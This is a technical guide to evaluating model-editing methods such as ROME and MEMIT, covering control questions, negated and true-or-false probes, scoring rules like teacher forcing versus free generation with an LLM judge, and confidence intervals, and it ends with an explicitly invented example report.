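A language model can write the questions. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for three facts related to the subject that the unedited model is likely to know. The prompt rules out questions about presidents and prime ministers, because other edits in the same batch often change those. Controls for any batch need to be checked against its other edits in the same way. If another edit moves Portugal to Asia, the model will fail the Portugal control because it has correctly adopted that edit.

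The tester should also put every control question to the unedited model. Before editing, LLaDA gave the expected answer to only 18% of Park and Jo's questions about neighbouring subjects, and Dream to 17%. After 500 edits with MEMIT, they scored 19% and 20%. MEMIT had barely changed either model on this measure, but a reader who saw only the later scores might conclude that it had badly damaged both. In *SUIT*, by contrast, the unedited models score 100% on the CounterFact controls because the filter keeps only questions they answer correctly.

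For zsRE, *SUIT* uses the standard locality test, which compares the edited model's answers to control questions with the unedited model's. The results depend heavily on how much of each answer has to match. For AlphaEdit on GPT-J, 94% of the control answers kept their first token, but only 42% kept their first four. A change in the later tokens may be harmless rewording, so a low score on this test doesn't always mean that the edit has affected unrelated facts.

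The control questions should test the same edits as the alias questions, so that the tester can count how many edits pass both. The two pass rates alone don't determine that number, because if 80% of edits pass the alias question and 70% pass the controls, the share that pass both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

### Negated questions and true-or-false questions

Controls can also keep the subject and relation but change what the sentence claims. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding "not". After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should no longer say "English" when it completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

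They also turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the model whether it was true or false. This tests whether the model can use the new fact when the answer isn't the word the editor trained it to produce.

They tested nine editors on two models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and leaving earlier batches in place. These percentages are for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B. The datasets include Multi-CounterFact, a version of CounterFact, and MQuAKE, which other researchers built to test multi-step reasoning.

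| Dataset | New answer, plain question | New answer, negated question | Accepts the new fact as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |

On three of the four datasets, the model usually gave the new answer even when the question ruled it out. Liu and colleagues conclude that editors rely on shortcuts, linking the last token of the subject's name to the new answer, while the words between them have little influence. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for questions about other relations. But Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets is too strong, because on Wiki-CounterFact, Llama-3 gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions, depending on the editor.

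The negated questions also lack a baseline. Before the edit, "English" correctly completes the sentence about what Darrieux's mother tongue is not. An unedited model might therefore produce it fairly often, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often it does. A tester who uses negated questions should ask them before and after the edit and report the increase.

Their reverse experiment is more convincing. They edited the model with a negated fact, that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, and then asked what her mother tongue is. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3 edited with MEMIT gave the ruled-out answer 81.5% of the time. The unedited model should answer "French", so its original answers can't explain this result.

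The true-or-false scores were even lower on Qwen2.5-7B, where MEMIT scored 37% on Multi-CounterFact and 15% on MQuAKE. Liu and colleagues' rule for which answers to count probably lowers these scores a little. It leaves out statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit, but keeps those that went from true to false. Suppose the unedited model labels 20 of 100 statements true. After the edit, 15 of those stay true, and 48 of the other 80 become true. Their rule gives 48 out of 85, or 56%, while leaving out all 20 would give 48 out of 80, or 60%. This difference is too small to explain the low scores.

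A bigger weakness is that "true" is always the right answer, so an editor can score well by making the model answer "true" to every question. This may have happened with EMMET on Qwen2.5. It succeeded on only 38% of the MQuAKE edits but scored 74% on the true-or-false questions, where the other eight editors scored between 12% and 17%.

An alias test can catch a model that agrees with everything by including statements the edited model should reject. After an edit that places Slovenia in Antarctica, the model should accept "The Republic of Slovenia is in Antarctica" and reject both "The Republic of Slovenia is in Europe" and "Portugal is in Antarctica".

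## Scoring the answers and reporting the result

The scoring rule can change a result more than the choice of editor does. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested ROME on 3,000 edits. Its success rate was 98.5% with the scoring that most editing papers use. The rate fell to 55.6% when they added a short instruction to the prompt, let the model write freely and had a second model judge the answers.

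### Five ways to score "University of Michigan"

An example included with EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for knowledge editing, changes where the software engineer Watts Humphrey went to university. The old answer is the Illinois Institute of Technology and the new answer is the University of Michigan. An alias question could ask about "Watts S. Humphrey" instead.

The usual rule is token accuracy under teacher forcing. The model never writes an answer of its own. At each position, the program feeds it the question and the correct answer so far, then checks whether its most probable next token is the right one. Suppose the new answer has three tokens and the edit hasn't carried over to the alias:

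| Text after the question | Model's next token | Required token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Illinois | University | Wrong |
| University | of | of | Right |
| University of | Michigan | Michigan | Right |

The score is two thirds, although the model would have answered "Illinois Institute of Technology" if it had written freely. The program replaced its wrong first token with the right one, after which "of" was easy to guess. A model that answers "University of Chicago" also gets two thirds, for its first two tokens. (Humphrey did study at Chicago, so that answer is true and owes nothing to the edit.)

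The problem with teacher forcing here is the partial credit. If an answer passes only when every token is right, teacher forcing gives the same result as letting the model write freely, always taking the most probable token, and checking whether its text begins with the new answer. A tester who has only teacher-forced results can therefore compute this stricter score from them.

Partial credit can be large even when the model can't answer the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama-3-8B on 2,000 zsRE control questions and had another model judge whether its replies matched the dataset's answers. Only 33% did. Token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions with matching replies and 37.6% on the rest, so it hardly distinguished the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

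Token accuracy is also a poor way to score controls. After Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, token accuracy on the control questions rose from 38.6% to 43.3%, even though the most probable first token had changed for more than half of the questions. Some of those changes may be harmless rewording, but a tester who saw only the higher accuracy would miss all of them.

Another common rule passes an edit if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The model may never write either. If "University of Michigan" has a probability of 4%, the old answer 3% and "University of Chicago" 60%, the edit passes. The result can also depend on whether the program uses each answer's total probability or its average per token. Suppose these are the token probabilities:

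| Answer | Token probabilities | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.5, 1, 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Illinois Institute of Technology | 0.3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The new answer has the higher total probability, and the model would write it. But the old answer has the higher average probability per token (the geometric mean, which corresponds to averaging the log-probabilities), because "Institute of Technology" is almost certain to follow once the model has written "Illinois".

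The remaining rules score the text the model writes. Exact match accepts only the expected string, so it rejects "UMich" and "He attended the University of Michigan". In the test by Liu and colleagues, only 0.5% of the unedited model's answers that the judge marked correct also passed a strict match. In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues searched the model's text for any known name of the new answer, a rule that accepts both Michigan replies. A model acting as judge can also accept wordings that nobody listed in advance.

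| Model's answer | Token accuracy | Exact match | Any known name | Good judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 3/3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| UMich | 2/3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Illinois Institute of Technology | 2/3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| University of Chicago | 2/3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The second and third rows assume that the model predicts the other two tokens correctly once the program supplies "University".)

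### When a name in the text isn't the answer

A search for names is cheap and easy to repeat, but all these answers could pass one even though none is a clean success:

| Model's answer | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| Watts Humphrey attended the Illinois Institute of Technology. | "UM" is inside "Humphrey" |
| He went to Michigan State University. | "Michigan" is on the list of names |
| The Illinois Institute of Technology, not the University of Michigan. | The text names both answers |
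| I can't confirm that he attended the University of Michigan. | The refusal repeats the name |
| The University of Michigan. He graduated from the Illinois Institute of Technology. | The search ignores the second sentence |

Matching whole words fixes the first problem. The second needs a better list, without short forms that also belong to other institutions. The other three are harder, because the program would have to work out what the text means. It's better to have the program score the clear cases and send any text that contains both answers, a negation or a refusal to a judge. Failing every text that contains the old answer would fail correct answers such as "the University of Michigan, not the Illinois Institute of Technology".

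The score also depends on how much text the program reads. Cohen and colleagues stopped the model after 20 tokens, which would hide a return to the old answer in the next sentence. Rosati and Gonzales (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, found that some editing methods drifted from the facts much more than others in longer text, and that internal consistency was a common problem. A tester who wants to know whether the edit holds for an alias should score the first answer and record any later contradiction separately.

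A judge can do both with a prompt like this:

```text
Question: {question}
Names of the new answer: {new_names}
Names of the old answer: {old_names}
Text to classify: {output}

Classify what the text claims, even if you believe it is false.
Label the first answer it gives:
NEW, OLD, BOTH (it presents both as correct), OTHER,
or NONE (a refusal, or no answer).
Then reply YES or NO: does the text later contradict that answer?
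```

The line about false claims is there because edits in these tests are usually false, and the judge might otherwise mark the new answer wrong for contradicting where Humphrey really studied. The tester should not tell the judge which editor produced the text. A person should also label a random sample of a few hundred outputs, so that the tester can publish how often the judge's labels differ from the person's.

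### What the Mirage study measured

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called QAEdit from three existing question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. It has 19,249 records, each with a question and its true answer. They tested six editors on three models, using only questions that the unedited model got wrong. They repeated the test on 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact.

The researchers scored each edit in two ways. The usual method used a bare question and teacher forcing, and gave credit for each matching token. The second method put an instruction to answer before the question, let the model write until it stopped normally, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answer. Averaged over all editors and models, success on the edit question fell from about 96% with the first method to 39% on QAEdit, 44% on zsRE and 56% on CounterFact with the second. Harder questions can't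 be the main reason, because the drops were also large on the two older datasets, zsRE and CounterFact.

To see which change mattered most, they ran separate comparisons on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit records. Put together, the results show the effect of one change at a time, as percentages:

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
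| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Let the model write its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Replace token accuracy with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Let the model choose where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

(FT-M is a version of fine-tuning that trains one layer on the whole answer. WISE keeps edits in a second memory and uses a router to choose between it and the original one.)

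ROME's score drops 23 points at the last step, more than at any other. In the earlier steps, the program cut the model's text to the length of the correct answer, which hid anything the model wrote after that. In one example, the model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then repeated his name until it stopped. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe fault because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer.

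Some of that last loss is irrelevant to an alias test, because the judge was told to mark repeated answers wrong. Repetition matters to someone using the edited model, but a model that writes "University of Michigan" five times has still connected the new answer with the alias. This is another reason to score the first answer separately from the rest.

GRACE's results suggest how much teacher forcing can inflate the score of a model that gets the answers wrong. Its strict matching rule probably stopped applying the edits once the instruction changed the prompt. That would leave the unedited model, which had answered all these questions incorrectly. GRACE still scored 41.2% on token accuracy with teacher forcing, compared with 0.3% when it wrote its own answers and a judge graded them.

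Yao and colleagues seem to have given partial credit, so the same effect may have raised their alias scores, though probably by less. When SERAC can't match a question to an edit, it uses the unedited model to answer. Its alias score was only 17.8%, so the unedited model probably scored no higher than that. Partial credit raises scores, so it can't explain why theirs are lower than those in RippleEdits.

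QAEdit has no alias questions. Scores on its paraphrases, which GPT-4 wrote, dropped similarly, from 78% to 35% on average. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another without resetting the model. Under the stricter scoring, FT-M succeeded on 40.5% of the edit questions, while the other editors averaged only about 3%. An alias test after that many edits would mostly measure damage to the model. Some newer work has adopted the stricter approach. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, from 2026, treats free generation as a core measure.

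### How EasyEdit scores alias questions

EasyEdit's developers added a script for Yang and colleagues' evaluation in March 2025 and kept the older scoring, so testers can use either.

The toolkit includes the subject-replacement questions of Yao and colleagues in a folder for portability. According to *Evaluate*, a documentation page from ZJUNLP, the research group behind EasyEdit, the program scores reliability and generalisation by comparing the most probable token at each position with the target and averaging the results. *程序运行pipeline*, a Chinese guide to the code, lists the portability function with these scores under teacher forcing and treats the judge as a separate method. A standard run therefore almost certainly gives partial credit on alias questions.

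Anyone using the toolkit should run the judge on the alias questions as well, save the full text of every answer, and record the exact version of the code. In a GitHub discussion about reproducing portability results, a maintainer said that EasyEdit's metrics had gone through several versions, which might explain the inconsistent results.

### How an average can hide the alias result

KnowEdit is a collection of editing datasets that Zhang, Yao and colleagues released with their 2024 survey. One of them, WikiData_counterfact, has 885 test edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits. EasyEdit's documentation lists a single portability score for each editor on this dataset, defined as the average of all its scores for aliases, one-step reasoning and logical consequences.

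If the three scores count equally, the average puts almost no limit on alias accuracy. ROME's portability on Llama-2-7B is 55.9%, so its three scores add up to about 168. Its alias accuracy could be 100%, with 34% on each of the others, or it could be zero, with 84% on each. The same calculation for other editors gives:

| Editor | Portability | Lowest possible alias accuracy | Highest possible alias accuracy |
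|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 76.1 | 28 | 100 |
| FT-M | 74.4 | 23 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 58.6 | 0 | 100 |
| ROME | 55.9 | 0 | 100 |
| FT-L | 33.6 | 0 | 100 |

Even FT-L, which has the lowest portability, could have the best alias accuracy. Such a large gap between alias accuracy and other scores is plausible, since ROME on GPT-J scored 98.6% on aliases and 5.5% on logical consequences in the Popular subset of RippleEdits.

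EasyEdit returns a separate result for each kind of portability question, both before and after the edit, so the output already includes the alias score and testers don't need to average it with the others.

### How precise is the score?

For a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If ROME's 37.4% in the test by Yao and colleagues came from the 293 zsRE questions, its margin of error is 5.5 points, which gives an interval of roughly 32% to 43%. Partial credit would make the interval a little narrower, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than passes and failures.

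The formula fails near 0% and 100%. For 18 passes out of 18, it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, runs from 82% to 100%.

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, but aliases of one subject share the same edit. If the edit is weak, it will probably fail on several of them. When every subject has $m$ aliases and the correlation between results for the same subject is $\rho$, the variance is larger than the formula assumes by a factor called the design effect:

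$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In the Popular subset of RippleEdits, an edit has 4.7 alias questions on average. Suppose a test has 100 subjects with that average, so 470 questions, and a score of 60%:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 470 | ±4.4 points |
| 0.2 | 1.74 | 270 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 165 | ±7.5 points |
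| 1 | 4.70 | 100 | ±9.6 points |

If results for the same subject have a correlation of 0.5, the 470 questions give about as much information as 165 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, every alias of a subject gives the same result, so the extra names add no information.

Uneven numbers of aliases make this worse. Suppose 90 subjects have three aliases each and ten have 20. The average is still 4.7, but $m$ in the formula should now be the sum of the squared numbers divided by their total:

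$$\frac{90 \times 3^2 + 10 \times 20^2}{470} \approx 10.2$$

With the same correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.6, so the questions provide only as much information as 84 independent ones. That is fewer than the number of subjects, because ten subjects supply more than 40% of the questions.

Averaging each subject's aliases first prevents this. The tester can then get an interval by resampling the subjects: draw 100 of them at random with replacement, average their scores, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval. In Python, with one list of passes (1) and failures (0) per subject:

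```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
means = np.array([np.mean(r) for r in results])
draws = rng.choice(means, size=(10_000, len(means))).mean(axis=1)
low, high = np.percentile(draws, [2.5, 97.5])
```

To compare two editors, the tester should resample the difference between their scores on each subject. Suppose they score 60% and 66% on the same 100 subjects, each with an interval of 7.5 points either way. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference can still exclude zero, because both editors usually score low on the same subjects and the differences therefore vary less than the scores do. If the standard deviation of the differences is 25 points, the interval for the six-point gap is about 1 to 11 points.

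### An example report

The figures below are invented, but they use the same percentages as the earlier examples. The test covers both wordings and both kinds of name, and it separates known aliases from unknown ones. It begins with the setup:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Editor and model | Editor A on an eight-billion-parameter model, which the tester resets after each edit |
| Edits | 150, with failed edits counted as failures throughout |
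| Subjects left out | 40, for lack of two valid aliases |
| Aliases | 300, with one from Wikidata and one generated name per subject, always of different types |
| Known aliases | 180, for which the unedited model gives the old answer |
| Scoring | Free generation up to 50 tokens; a pass means that the first answer is the new answer and the text doesn't present the old one as equally correct |
| Judge | Model name and version, with the full prompt in an appendix |
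| Check on the judge | One person labelled 200 answers and disagreed on four |
| Intervals | 95%, by resampling subjects, or Wilson where each subject has at most one question |

The results follow, with the number of questions beside every percentage:

| Result | New answer | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording and name** | | | |
| Original wording, original name | 147 of 150 | 98% | 94–99% |
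| New wording, original name | 135 of 150 | 90% | 84–94% |
| Original wording, alias | 180 of 300 | 60% | 53–67% |
| New wording, alias | 105 of 300 | 35% | 28–42% |
| **Aliases, original wording** | | | |
| Known | 162 of 180 | 90% | 85–95% |
| Not known | 18 of 120 | 15% | 8–22% |
| **Known aliases by source** | | | |
| Wikidata | 97 of 105 | 92% | 86–96% |
| Generated | 65 of 75 | 87% | 77–93% |
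| **Known aliases by type** | | | |
| Full form | 77 of 80 | 96% | 90–99% |
| Abbreviation | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% |
| Nickname | 23 of 30 | 77% | 59–88% |
| Other | 26 of 30 | 87% | 70–95% |
| **Controls (a low share is good)** | | | |
| Another subject with a similar name | 6 of 150 | 4% | 2–8% |
| Another subject, same relation | 3 of 150 | 2% | 1–6% |
| Same alias, another relation | 15 of 150 | 10% | 6–16% |

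The report should also include what the model wrote when it didn't give the new answer. Of the 120 failures on aliases in the original wording, 84 gave the old answer, 24 gave a different one, 9 presented both answers as correct and 3 gave no answer. In 12 of the 180 passes, the text later returned to the old answer.

In these results, Editor A's edits usually carry over to other names the model knows, but they fail much more often when the question is also reworded. The five-point gap between Wikidata and generated names is too small to interpret with so few questions. The last control is worth examining further, because the model gives the new answer to a different question about the same alias in one case in ten.
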